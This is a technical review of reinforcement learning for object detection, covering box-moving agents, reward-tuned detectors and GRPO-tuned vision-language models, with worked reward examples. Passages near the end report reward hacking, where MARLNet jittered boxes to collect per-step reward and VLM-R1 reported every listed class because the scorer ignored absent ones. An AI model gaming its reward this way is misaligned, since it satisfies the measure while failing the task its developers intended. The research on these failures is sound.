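In *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Caicedo and Lazebnik set out the design that most later work builds on. They trained a separate agent for each class of object, such as cars. Each agent has nine actions. Eight move the box left, right, up or down, or make it bigger, smaller, fatter or taller. The ninth, called the trigger, ends the search and reports the current box as a detection. Each change shifts the box's edges by 20% of its current width or height, so the steps get smaller as the box shrinks. A lower percentage slowed the search, and a higher one made it harder to place the box accurately.

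The state has two parts. For the first, the system crops the image to the box plus a 16-pixel margin, resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through a convolutional network already trained to classify images. This gives 4,096 numbers. The second part records the last ten actions as 90 binary digits, nine per action. Without this history the agent can get stuck alternating between left and right moves, and Caicedo and Lazebnik found that including it added about 3 percentage points of average precision. The benefit may depend on the design, because Samiei and Li tested a related agent that repeatedly zooms into one of five parts of its current box, and it did slightly better without any history.

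A deep Q-network (DQN) turns the state into an estimated value for each of the nine actions. Its rewards compare the box with the labelled one:

$$r_{\text{move}} = \operatorname{sign}\big(\text{IoU}(b',g)-\text{IoU}(b,g)\big), \qquad r_{\text{trigger}} = \begin{cases}+3 & \text{if } \text{IoU}(b,g)\ge 0.6\\ -3 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $b$ is the box before the move, $b'$ is the box after it, and $g$ is the labelled box. The benchmark's IoU threshold is 0.5, but Caicedo and Lazebnik set the trigger's threshold at 0.6 to encourage tighter boxes. With a threshold above 0.6, the agent learned to trigger only on clearly visible objects and tended to avoid objects partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

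Suppose the current box is [0, 0, 100, 100], giving the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels, and the object is at [40, 0, 140, 100]. The overlap is 60 pixels wide and the IoU is 6,000/14,000, or 0.43. Triggering now would cost 3. A move to the right shifts the box by 20 pixels, which raises the IoU to 8,000/12,000, or 0.67, and earns 1. The agent could now trigger and collect 3. But a second move to the right makes the box fit exactly and earns another 1 before the trigger. With a discount factor of 0.9, which later box-moving agents used, that is worth

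$$1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$$

so moving once more is better than stopping. After that, every further move lowers the IoU, and the trigger is the best action.

Rounding rewards to plus or minus 1 matters in this example. If the reward were the change in IoU, the agent would earn only 0.33 for the second move, and its total of 3.03 would hardly differ from the 3 for triggering at once. Caicedo and Lazebnik report that such small differences confused the agent. The drawback of rounding is that the agent earns the same reward for raising the IoU from 0.60 to 0.61 as for raising it from 0.43 to 0.67.

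The trigger reward also has to be the right size. Samiei and Li noticed that their agent often failed to trigger in time and kept shrinking the box, so they raised the reward from 3 to 6 and then to 10. The agent then triggered far too early. On images of aeroplanes, its average IoU fell from 0.40 to 0.21 with a reward of 6 and to 0.23 with a reward of 10. At a discount of 0.9 and a trigger reward of 10, the agent gains nothing by making one more improving move before it triggers, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With a reward of 6, the extra move should still return more (6.4 against 6), so the early stops at that setting probably came from errors in the learned values.

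### Training with the answer at hand

An agent that explores at random rarely ends up with a good box. During training, however, the program can use the labelled box to calculate which moves would raise the IoU, so Caicedo and Lazebnik had the agent explore by choosing at random among only those moves. Over the first five of 15 passes through the training images, the share of exploratory moves fell from 100% to 10%, and the agent increasingly followed its own estimates. Exploring this way brings the method close to supervised learning, because the labels already show which actions are right.

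At test time the agent has no labels and no count of the objects in an image. It gets 200 steps. After each trigger, or after 40 steps without one, the search restarts with a box three quarters the size of the image, placed in one of the four corners. The program draws a black cross over each reported region to keep the agent from finding the same object again.

### What the agent found and missed

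Caicedo and Lazebnik tested the agents on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of everyday objects. The agents reached an mAP of 46.1. R-CNN, a detector of the time that classified thousands of candidate regions per image, reached 54.2. The best other method that worked without candidate regions reached 40.2. For cars, the agent's average precision was 58.8, against 71.0 for R-CNN, and for people it was 45.7, against 54.2.

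These scores also depended on a second classifier, which rated every region the agent had visited. The mAP was 43.9 when counting only the boxes on which the agent triggered. The agent's values could not serve as confidence scores because they estimate future reward, not the chance that a box contains a car.

Half of the correct detections took 11 steps or fewer, and 11% needed no move because the object already filled most of the image. The average was 25.6 steps because a few searches took very long. The agents' ten highest-rated regions per image covered 50% of the objects, while methods that propose regions without regard to class covered about 30% or less with the same number. But the agents' recall levelled off at 71%, even after they had visited 4,000 regions per image (200 for each class). For most other methods, recall was 10 to 25 percentage points higher with a similar number of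 regions. This shortfall matters more for a car, which has to detect every road user, than the agents' advantage with ten regions.

Most of the missed objects (78%) were in images with several objects of the same class. The black cross explains some of these misses, because it covers a third of the reported box and can hide a neighbouring object that the agent has not yet found. It can also leave enough of the first object visible for the agent to report it twice. Caicedo and Lazebnik tried blacking out the whole box, which hid even more of the surroundings. They also tried a penalty for returning to a known region, which made training unstable.

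Such scenes are common in traffic, where cars park in rows and pedestrians cross in groups. Non-maximum suppression can also discard the detection of one of two people standing close together, but only after the network has evaluated both. The cross alters the image itself, so the network never receives an unobstructed view of the second person.

Object size affected the agent more than any other property, mainly because the agent had trouble with small objects in cluttered regions. In a road scene, many of these are distant pedestrians and cyclists. The agent was somewhat less sensitive than R-CNN to whether objects were partly hidden or cut off.

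Each region took 7.74 ms to process on a 2015 workstation, so 200 steps took 1.54 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 m in that time. Three agents that searched one after another for cars, pedestrians and cyclists would take 4.6 seconds, during which the car would travel 64 m. Current hardware is much faster, but it cannot run the steps of one search in parallel, because each region depends on the previous move.

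### Choosing where to propose boxes

Pirinen and Sminchisescu's *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Region Proposal Networks for Object Detection* (2018) instead uses an agent to select regions within Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The first stage of Faster R-CNN scores template boxes at every position in the image and passes on the most promising ones, which the second stage classifies and corrects. In the modified system, drl-RPN, the agent chooses which boxes to pass on. At each step it either stops or picks a point, and all template boxes in an area around that point, a quarter of the image's height and a quarter of its width, go to the second stage. The system stores the classes found there in a memory that influences the agent's next choice and the final confidence scores.

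This system avoids two weaknesses of the box-moving agent. It uses one policy for all classes, and it records visited locations in a separate grid instead of covering parts of the image with marks. The classifier can process two overlapping pedestrians in the same step.

Each step subtracts 0.075 from the agent's reward. When the agent finds a better box for an object, it receives the gain in IoU divided by the highest IoU that any candidate box could reach. Boxes with an IoU below 0.5 add no reward. When the agent stops, it receives a penalty equal to the share of the highest IoU that it has not reached. For example, if the best candidate for a car has an IoU of 0.8 and the first step finds a box with 0.6, the reward is 0.6/0.8 − 0.075 = 0.675, and the penalty for stopping there is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A second step that finds the best candidate adds 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175 and also removes the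 final penalty. The penalty for a car that the agent never finds is 1.

With these rewards alone, the agent tended to stop too soon. Early in training it picked poor locations, so most further steps brought a penalty, and it learned to stop before it had learned where to look. Pirinen and Sminchisescu fixed this by rewarding the two decisions separately. The part of the policy that chooses the location receives the actual reward. The part that decides whether to continue receives the reward for the best available location if that is higher, so it is not penalised for the other part's bad choices.

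On PASCAL VOC 2007, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 73.5, and drl-RPN reached 75.2 with an average of four steps per image. With the number of steps fixed at 12, it reached 76.4. A fixed-step agent needed at least seven steps to beat the one that chose when to stop. On COCO, a larger collection with more crowded photographs, drl-RPN raised mAP from 22.3 to 23.4 under a stricter measure. Its advantage over Faster R-CNN was generally larger in images with many objects, where the memory also helped more.

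Pirinen and Sminchisescu trained the detector's second stage together with the agent. Without this joint training, mAP fell by 2.0 points, which cancels most or all of the gain. drl-RPN was slower than Faster R-CNN. It sent more boxes to the second stage, and each step added about 13 ms, or roughly 160 ms for 12 steps. They also trained a version that takes the penalty for each step as an input, so a user can trade accuracy for speed after training.

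### Correcting a 3D box from one camera

Self-driving cars need 3D boxes, which are hardest to place with a single camera. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the box-moving idea to this problem in *Reinforced Axial Refinement Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection*. Their agent, RAR-Net, starts with a 3D box from an existing single-camera detector and corrects it. Seven numbers describe the box: three for position, three for size and one for heading. At each step, the agent can raise or lower one of these numbers by a fixed amount or leave the box alone, which makes 15 possible actions.

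RAR-Net is a DQN that receives two images at each step. One is a crop of the camera image around the current box. The other is a drawing of the box in the same view, with a different colour for each face and darker colours for greater distance. The agent moves the box forwards, backwards or sideways along the car's own axes, so "forwards" always means towards the front of the car, whichever way it is facing.

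The reward for a move is again plus or minus 1, depending on whether the 3D IoU rises or falls. When the boxes do not overlap, the reward depends on whether the changed number moved towards its true value. At the end, the agent gets 3 if the IoU is at least 0.7 and loses 3 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues trained the network with supervision. They shifted each labelled box at random to create 300 examples and taught the network to choose the most needed correction.

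They then removed or replaced one part of the design at a time. The scores are 3D average precision (AP) for cars on the KITTI validation set at the easy level, with an IoU threshold of 0.7. MonoGRNet, a one-camera detector, supplied the initial boxes.

| Version | 3D AP |
|---|---:|
| MonoGRNet without refinement | 13.84 |
| Full RAR-Net | 18.25 |
| Supervised training only | 13.96 |
| Box drawn over the camera image | 10.88 |
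| Moves along the camera's axes | 5.34 |
| All seven numbers changed at once | 2.27 |
| Corrections of any size | 1.81 |
| Box given as numbers, not as a drawing | 0.40 |

Without reinforcement learning, refinement improved the detector by only 0.12 points, so nearly all of the gain depended on reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the order of the corrections, because turning the box first, for instance, can make its position easier to judge. Another possible reason is that supervised training used boxes with random errors, while reinforcement learning also trained the network on the boxes that its own earlier moves produced. The other rows show that the method is fragile, as five of the altered designs made the boxes worse than leaving them alone.

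On KITTI's test set, with initial boxes from the detector M3D-RPN, AP at the moderate difficulty level rose from 9.71 to 11.01. Weak detectors gained the most. On validation data, one rose from 5.85 to 14.25 at the easy level. A stronger detector, also trained on depth data, gained 0.51 points, and only after Liu and colleagues reduced the step size.

The step size also limits how large an error the agent can correct. Each step is 5% of the car's corresponding dimension, or 0.2 m lengthwise for a car 4 m long, so a search of 20 steps can move the box forwards or backwards by at most 4 m. Larger steps reach farther, but they occasionally carried a box from one car to its neighbour, leaving the first car with no box and the second with two. False detections also sometimes ended up on a real car that already had a correct box. At test time, Liu and colleagues gave each step a 5% chance of being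 a random action, which is about one per 20-step search.

### Why single-pass detectors prevailed

Running RAR-Net for ten steps added 0.3 seconds to the original detector's time. This delay is small next to the 2 seconds needed by the detector Liu and colleagues used for comparison, but current detectors are much faster. *StereoDETR* (2025), which uses two cameras, takes 17.6 ms per frame on KITTI. A car at 100 km/h travels 0.5 m in that time and more than 8 m in 0.3 seconds. RAR-Net can process all the objects in a frame together, so its delay grows little with the amount of traffic, whereas the agent of Caicedo and Lazebnik has to find them one after another.

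Refinement also cannot correct the most dangerous error, which is missing an object entirely. RAR-Net only receives boxes that a detector has already produced. It can lower a measured miss rate by moving badly placed boxes close enough to count as detections, but it cannot add a box for a pedestrian or car that the detector missed, so the planner still cannot account for that object.

Agents that search from scratch could in principle find missed objects, but they depend heavily on their first moves. In Samiei and Li's zooming agent, each choice confines the search to part of the previous box, so the agent cannot return to an object that its first choice excludes. Their agent with the eight free moves can return, but it had only ten steps per image at test time and reached an average IoU of 0.20 for cars, against 0.41 for cats, which tend to fill more of a photograph. The zooming agent reached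 0.28 for cars and 0.52 for cats.

Meanwhile, supervised detectors adopted the useful part of the idea, which is correcting a box in steps. *MonoMIP* (Ulurak and Kıraç, 2026) also detects cars with one camera, but its steps are layers of a single network. A first branch estimates each object's position. Several layers then look up image features around that position on a bird's-eye-view grid, and each layer outputs a correction to the box. Training compares the box after every layer with the label. The network doesn't need trial and error, because the right correction from any starting point can be calculated from the label. Since each layer corrects the previous layer's box, the network also trains on its own intermediate errors.

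MonoMIP has an AP of 21.66 for cars at moderate difficulty on the KITTI test set, almost twice RAR-Net's 11.01. Network designs improved in the six years between the two, so the difference does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. MonoMIP's result does show that step-by-step correction can be accurate without reinforcement learning.

### New attempts in 2026

In *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization*, Singh and Singh (2026) returned to moving boxes directly. Their agent, MARLNet, starts with boxes from Faster R-CNN and can shift or resize them by up to 5% per step, for at most 15 steps. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward includes a penalty for abrupt changes between successive moves.

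On PASCAL VOC 2012, the detector alone had an mAP of 0.490. Adding MARLNet lowered it to 0.437, and adding a plain PPO agent without MARLNet's penalty lowered it to 0.452. Both agents also lowered mAP on drone images, where the detector was much weaker. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose slightly, from 50.4% to 51.5% on VOC with MARLNet. The agent took only 1.0 to 1.2 steps on average, so it did little step-by-step searching, but it still added 32 ms to the detector's 52 ms.

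Singh and Singh attribute the result to the agent's image features, which they say come from the same network as the detector's and so add no new information. But by their own description, the detector uses the network ResNet-50 and the agent uses a different one, EfficientNet-B0. Another possible explanation is that training searches on VOC ended as soon as the IoU reached 0.6, so the agent had little practice improving boxes that were already good. That would fit the results, since AP hardly changed at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but dropped from 0.544 to 0.491 at 0.75.

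An earlier version of the reward taught the agent never to stop. It rewarded the agent at every step in proportion to the current IoU, about 0.42 at the start, and added a bonus for stopping on a good box. Fifteen steps at 0.42 add up to 6.3, while the bonus was typically no more than 6.0. The agent jittered the box until its steps ran out, a simple form of reward hacking, and mAP fell to 0.035. A second term made this worse by rewarding the agent for keeping the box moving at its previous speed, when the box should slow down near the object.

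Researchers have revived the idea in another form with vision-language models. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) used one to find the object described by a phrase. The model outputs a box, receives the image again with that box drawn on it, and revises its answer twice. They trained it first on examples of corrections and then with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that scores each sampled output against others for the same input.

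Revision made the boxes less accurate under selection rules that a real system could apply. The original model's boxes were correct in 79.6% of cases, by the usual standard of an IoU of at least 0.5. After GRPO, the first box was correct in 79.4% of cases and the last in 73.9%, while choosing the box that the model rated most likely to be correct gave 76.2%. Revision raised accuracy to 82.0% only when the best of the three boxes was counted for each image, and picking that box requires the correct answer. GRPO had mainly taught the model to change its boxes less, since without it the last box was correct in only 64.0% of cases.

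Tripathy and Krishnan also drew the true box on the image in place of the model's own. The average IoU after one revision was 0.68, compared with 0.67 when they drew the model's own box. The model made almost no use of the drawn box, even when it was correct.

Stepwise search has done better on computer screens. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to move a cursor to a button or icon and stop there. Its reward depends on the final position, with penalties for stopping off the target, leaving the target after reaching it, ending farther away than the first guess, and returning to the same point. On a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots, the model was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 50.1% for an earlier model that answers in one step. It finished within two steps 95% of the time.

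Part of this gain probably comes from the extra detail available after the first step. For large screenshots, the system crops the area around the first guess and uses that crop in later steps. *Learn from Move* (2026) describes a similar method in which only the cursor moves and the screenshot stays the same. After reinforcement learning, this method averaged 67.37% over five benchmarks, compared with 66.72% for answering in one step.

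## Fine-tuning a detector on the score it is judged by

The box-moving agents in the previous section add a second network to the detector, but reinforcement learning can also change the detector's own weights. Researchers first train the detector on labelled boxes as usual, then continue training it with a reward that resembles the benchmark score. This tuning doesn't change the detector's layers, so each step of its calculation takes as long as before.

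### Why the loss and the score disagree

A supervised loss adds up the errors of separate predictions, whereas average precision (AP) depends on whether each box passes the matching threshold and on how the confidence scores rank the boxes across a whole dataset. In the four-car scene from the first section, the detections in order of confidence were a hit, a hit, a false detection, a hit and a false detection, and AP was 0.69. Suppose the third-ranked box, a false detection, has a confidence of 0.60 and the hit ranked just below it has 0.50. If training raises the hit's confidence to 0.59, the loss falls but AP stays at 0.69. At 0.61 the two boxes swap places and AP rises to 0.75.

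The matching threshold has the same effect on box positions, since a car box on KITTI counts as a match only at an IoU of 0.7 or higher. Almost every small change to the weights therefore leaves AP the same, and the rest make it jump. The gradient of AP is zero where AP stays the same and undefined where it jumps, so it cannot be used to update the weights.

Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, point out that detector designs deal with this mismatch only indirectly, using methods that help the score without making it the training goal. Non-maximum suppression deletes duplicate boxes afterwards, and the focal loss changes the balance between objects and background.

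### From a score to a gradient

Suppose a network gives every possible set of boxes $y$ for an image $x$ a probability $P(y \mid x; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Its expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y P(y \mid x;\theta)\,R(x,y)$$

The reward $R$ is a fixed number for each set of boxes, so only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla\log P$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla P(y \mid x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log P(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

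The right-hand side is an average over the network's own outputs, so a program can estimate it without the gradient of $R$ by sampling a few sets of boxes and scoring them.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise in this estimate. It does not change the average, provided the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, because all the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log P\big] = b\sum_y \nabla P = b\,\nabla\sum_y P = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

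Suppose a network is equally likely to output two sets of boxes, with rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. Without a baseline, training makes whichever set it samples more likely, even the worse one, and the better set wins only because its push is slightly stronger. With a baseline of 0.6, training makes the first set more likely and the second less likely. Pinto and colleagues sample two outputs for each image and use the reward of the second, $y'$, as the baseline for the first:

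$$\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big)\,\nabla\log P(y \mid x;\theta)$$

This method needs a network that assigns probabilities to its outputs. PointPillars and CenterPoint don't assign probabilities to box positions, because they calculate a single value for each coordinate. A network that outputs boxes as a sequence of tokens (entries from a fixed vocabulary) gives each token a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sequence. Most reward-tuned detectors work this way.

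### Scoring a group of answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from a larger group of answers to the same input. It converts their rewards $r_i$ into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a network outputs four boxes for one car, with IoUs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. Each box's advantage is its IoU minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the two better boxes more likely and the two worse ones less likely, with the strongest changes for the best and the worst.

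Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Four boxes with IoUs of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 get the same advantages as four boxes whose IoUs are evenly spaced but much further apart, although the differences between the first four hardly matter. If all the rewards are equal, the group provides no training signal. *VD-DeepStack* (2026), which describes a model for finding defects in images, therefore kept only the 11,000 prompts for which four sampled answers had received different rewards.

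This limits what a detector can learn about missed objects. If none of the sampled answers includes a half-hidden child, the miss lowers every answer's score by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels the penalty. The detector can learn to report the child more often only if at least one sampled answer includes the child.

Each update also has a limit. For a token with probability ratio $\rho$ (its new probability divided by its old one), GRPO maximises

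$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token from a good answer has no further effect once it has become 20% more likely. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains that all tokens in an answer share one advantage. If an answer with nineteen good boxes and one invented box scores above average, training makes the invented box more likely too.

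### An image detector tuned for recall and precision

Pinto and colleagues gave the first broad demonstration of reward tuning in computer vision, on four tasks including object detection. Their detector outputs each box as four coordinates, each rounded to one of 1,000 values, plus a class and a confidence score. They trained it on labelled photographs, first from the large Objects365 collection and then from COCO. They then tuned it for 100,000 steps with the two-sample method.

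The first reward, for recall, is the number of labelled objects that at least one box matches, minus 0.3 for every duplicate match. If four boxes match four different objects and two more boxes match one of those objects again, the reward is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. Fine-tuning on this reward raised average recall on COCO from 54.4% to 68.4%.

Mean average precision (mAP) cannot be the reward for a single image, so Pinto and colleagues instead averaged the recall reward over several IoU thresholds and weighted each class according to its frequency. A separate supervised loss trained the network to give each box a confidence equal to its expected IoU. Together, the reward and this loss raised mAP from 39.2 to 54.3.

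Part of this 15-point gain comes from a weak starting point. The supervised model found few objects, a known problem with detectors that output sequences. Pix2seq, an earlier detector of the same type and size, reached 47.1 at a slightly higher image resolution by adding shifted and fake boxes to its training data. Other supervised methods can therefore recover perhaps half of the gain. But even without such boxes, the reward-tuned model beat Pix2seq by 7 points, and it also beat a larger version that scored 50.0.

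Pinto and colleagues doubt that their method could train a detector from scratch, because an untrained network would almost never produce a box that earns a reward. In their experiments on image captions, tuning mainly made good outputs more frequent. The supervised model already produced some excellent captions, but fewer than 5% of its samples scored above 125 on a standard measure, compared with more than half after tuning.

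### Tuning a lidar detector without labels

*Reward Finetuning for Faster and More Accurate Unsupervised Object Discovery* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used rewards to train a lidar detector without human labels. The method, DRIFT, needs recordings of several drives along the same roads. Walls and trees return laser points on every drive, while cars and pedestrians appear only on some, so a persistence score for each point can separate the fixed background from things that move. Clusters of moving points serve as rough labels for a first detector.

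DRIFT then rates each box $b$ by common-sense rules:

$$R(b) = \begin{cases} R_{\text{shape}}(b) + R_{\text{align}}(b) + R_{\text{count}}(b) & \text{if the box is plausible} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The shape term is high if the box is about the size of a typical car, pedestrian, cyclist or truck. The alignment term is high if the moving points lie near the sides of the box, because lidar beams hit the outside of an object. The count term adds 0.001 for every moving point in and around the box and subtracts 0.001 for every background point. A box is implausible if, for example, it contains fewer than four moving points, or more than 80% of its points are background.

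In each training step, the detector proposes boxes for one scene. The program makes 200 randomly shifted, resized and rotated copies of these boxes, scores them together with the originals and removes overlapping boxes. The highest-scoring boxes that remain become the labels for one ordinary supervised update.

Unlike a policy gradient, this reward ranking doesn't use the probability of a box, so it works with detectors that output only one value per coordinate. The reward determines which boxes become labels but not how much weight each one gets in training. DRIFT is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense, because it produces labels through trial and reward and then trains the detector on them with supervised learning.

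Luo and colleagues tested DRIFT on driving data from Lyft, with all road users combined into one class. They compared it with MODEST, an earlier method that repeatedly retrains a detector on its own filtered output, and with detectors trained on human labels. The table gives AP in bird's-eye view.

| Training | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.5, at 50–80 m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rough labels only | 23.9 | 10.5 | 1.2 |
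| MODEST, 600 passes through the data | 39.6 | 18.8 | 11.3 |
| DRIFT, 120 passes | 45.3 | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| Human labels from KITTI | 49.9 | 27.9 | 22.2 |
| Human labels from Lyft | 60.4 | 48.5 | 37.5 |

After nine hours of training, DRIFT was better than the earlier methods were after several days. It came close to a detector trained on labels from another place (KITTI, recorded in Germany), and beat it at the stricter threshold. A detector trained on human labels from DRIFT's own dataset was still much better, especially for distant objects.

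The method depends on every part of the reward. Luo and colleagues removed one part at a time in shorter runs, in which the full version reached an AP of 38.3 at an IoU of 0.5. Removing the shape term reduced AP to 22.4, and removing either the alignment term or the plausibility check reduced it to 0. The method also depends on making random copies of the detector's boxes. AP was 0 when the program ranked only the original boxes, and 0.6 when the random changes were twice as large.

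The rules also limit which objects DRIFT can learn to detect. A barrier that stands in the same place on every drive counts as background. An object with an unusual shape gets a low shape reward. A correct box around a distant pedestrian who returns only three laser points always scores 0, so almost any plausible box ranks above it.

### Lidar boxes written from near to far

*On the Feasibility and Opportunity of Autoregressive 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a lidar detector so that it can be trained directly with GRPO. The detector, AutoReg3D, encodes the point cloud in the usual way but outputs its boxes one at a time, starting with the nearest object. Each object takes ten tokens: one for class, three for position, three for size, one for heading and two for velocity. Positions and sizes are rounded to steps of 5 cm. Because each new box depends on the earlier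 ones, the network learns to avoid duplicates and doesn't need non-maximum suppression.

The order of the boxes matters because near objects hide distant ones. With supervised training alone, ordering the boxes from near to far gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 65.8 on nuScenes, compared with 56.3 for a random order.

Supervised training rewards the network only for giving a high probability to the exact right token. A position that is wrong by 5 cm can cost as much as one that is wrong by 5 m. For the GRPO stage, Huang and colleagues therefore used a reward based on IoU. For each class it works out as

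$$r_c = \frac{2\sum_i \text{IoU}_i}{n_{\text{labelled}} + n_{\text{predicted}}}$$

where $\text{IoU}_i$ is the best overlap of any predicted box of that class with labelled object $i$. The final reward is the average over classes. Suppose a scene has two pedestrians and the detector finds both, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6. The pedestrian reward is 2.8/4 = 0.70. An additional false box reduces it to 2.8/5 = 0.56, and leaving out the second pedestrian reduces it to 1.6/3 = 0.53. The reward treats the two errors as almost equally bad, although for a car the missed pedestrian is usually far worse.

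Huang and colleagues sampled eight sets of boxes per scene and tuned only the part of the network that outputs the boxes. The fine-tuning took about eight hours.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CenterPoint with the same encoder | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.8 |
| AutoReg3D, supervised only | 74.9 | 59.4 | 65.8 |
| AutoReg3D with GRPO | 74.5 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| AutoReg3D, supervised, coarser steps | 74.9 | 61.0 | 66.8 |

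GRPO helped the detector find more objects with only slightly lower precision, but the gain was less than one point of F1. Supervised training achieved the same by rounding positions more coarsely, though with a larger speed error. The gain may be small partly because the reward does not match the benchmark. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, so a slightly misplaced pedestrian box can count as correct there and still earn no IoU reward.

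AutoReg3D gives no confidence scores, so engineers cannot lower a threshold to find more objects. CenterPoint's recall rises from 60.3% to 85.3% if it reports every candidate, although precision falls to 6.8%. A planner or tracker could still use some of those low-scoring candidates. Like other detectors, AutoReg3D mostly fails on distant objects and those with few laser points. Its false boxes tend to follow the road and not overlap other boxes, which may make them harder for later stages to recognise as false.

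### Vision-language models and the question of generalization

Vision-language models already write their answers as tokens, so researchers can apply GRPO to them without changing the network. *Visual-RFT* (2025) describes a model that finds all objects of a named class. Its reward combines the average IoU of the reported boxes with terms for suitable confidence scores and for following the answer format. *VLM-R1* (2025) uses IoU as the reward for finding the one object that a phrase describes, and a reward based on mAP for finding all objects on a list.

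Both papers compare GRPO with supervised tuning on the same data. The results below are for their smaller models, with 2 and 3 billion weights.

| Test | Before tuning | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Visual-RFT*: 8 classes, 16 images of each | 19.6 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| *Visual-RFT*: 15 classes left out of tuning | 9.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 |
| *VLM-R1*: listed objects, COCO photographs | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
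| *VLM-R1*: phrases like those in training | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| *VLM-R1*: phrases that require reasoning | 56.5 | 54.8 | 63.1 |

The first three rows give mAP and the last two give the percentage of correct answers. GRPO's advantage was largest when there were few training images or the test differed from the training data. On phrases that required reasoning, supervised tuning made the model slightly worse, while GRPO improved it by almost 7 points. This is probably because supervised tuning trains the model to copy one exact answer, while GRPO rewards any answer with a good box and uses answers the model could already produce.

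A fairer comparison gives the supervised model additional training too. *3D-RFT*, presented at ICML 2026, does this for a model that finds objects in videos of rooms. On a test of finding objects in 3D from descriptions, the model reached 31.9% accuracy after one round of supervised training. A second supervised round raised this to 34.2%, while GRPO instead raised it to 38.2%. So more training explains only part of the gain. After a separate step that refines the boxes, the difference between the two methods shrank from 4 points to about 2.

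Other results suggest that GRPO is not generally better than supervised tuning. In *VLM-R1*, supervised tuning was slightly better at finding logos and landmarks, and GRPO lowered the score for objects described by their position from 47.9 to 42.9. Training data mattered even more. When COCO's one-word class names replaced the detailed descriptions in the training set, GRPO reduced mAP on COCO photographs from 14.2 to 12.6.

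During its original training on images and text, the model had probably seen most of the classes that *Visual-RFT* left out of tuning. GRPO made its knowledge of them easier to use. So the result does not show that a detector would recognise a kind of object missing from all its training data.

There is little evidence from driving. *Robust Object Detection for Autonomous Driving via Curriculum-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports gains of 2.1 to 3.1 points over supervised tuning, but those gains are on RefCOCO, a set of everyday photographs with descriptions. Huang and colleagues tested AutoReg3D on the same dataset that supplied its training scenes. Neither result shows whether reward tuning helps a detector in a new city or in snow.

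*3D Autonomous Vehicle Grounding Post-Training with Cosmos Reason 1 & 2* (Fasale and Jin, 2026) describes an NVIDIA recipe for finding vehicles in 3D that uses supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 80,000 labelled camera frames raised its mean IoU from 0 to 0.10 and its 3D average precision from 0 to 3.5%. The model writes each coordinate with about 15 decimal places, and the usual supervised loss penalises an error in the last decimal place as much as an error in the metres. An IoU reward would ignore the meaningless digits. But the recipe also shrinks each image to at most 40,960 pixels, roughly 200 by 200, and a different reward would not restore the lost detail.

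### How detection rewards go wrong

*VLM-R1* describes a clear case of reward hacking. Its first reward for finding listed objects was plain mAP, calculated for each image with COCO's official scoring program. That program ignores any class with no labelled object in the image, so boxes for absent objects did not lower the reward. The model learned to report every class on the list, often several times. On the full test set, where these boxes count as false detections, mAP fell from 14.2 before tuning to 11.8 after.

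The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{n_{\text{labelled}}}{n_{\text{predicted}}}\right)$$

A model that reports 20 boxes for four objects now keeps only a fifth of its reward. With this change, mAP rose to 21.1. But the penalty also made the models more conservative. In the largest, a 32-billion-weight model, GRPO raised precision from 57% to 74% but recall only from 48% to 49%. The gains in *3D-RFT* were similarly uneven, at 12.5 points in precision and 2.5 in recall.

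The reward in *Visual-RFT* can be higher when the model misses objects, because it averages only over the boxes that the model reports. Suppose an image shows five pedestrians. If the model reports only the easiest one, with an IoU of 0.9 and full confidence, its reward is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. If it also reports the other four, each with an IoU of 0.6 and full confidence, the average IoU falls to 0.66 and the reward to 1.66. GRPO would therefore make the answer that misses four pedestrians more likely. mAP still rose in the paper's tests, perhaps because the model had to find only one class at a time and many of the classes, such as trains and toilets, usually appear once per photograph.

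Images without the requested object need a separate scoring rule, because they have no labelled box to compare with the model's prediction. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) describes a model that is rewarded for stating that the object is absent and penalised for predicting a box.

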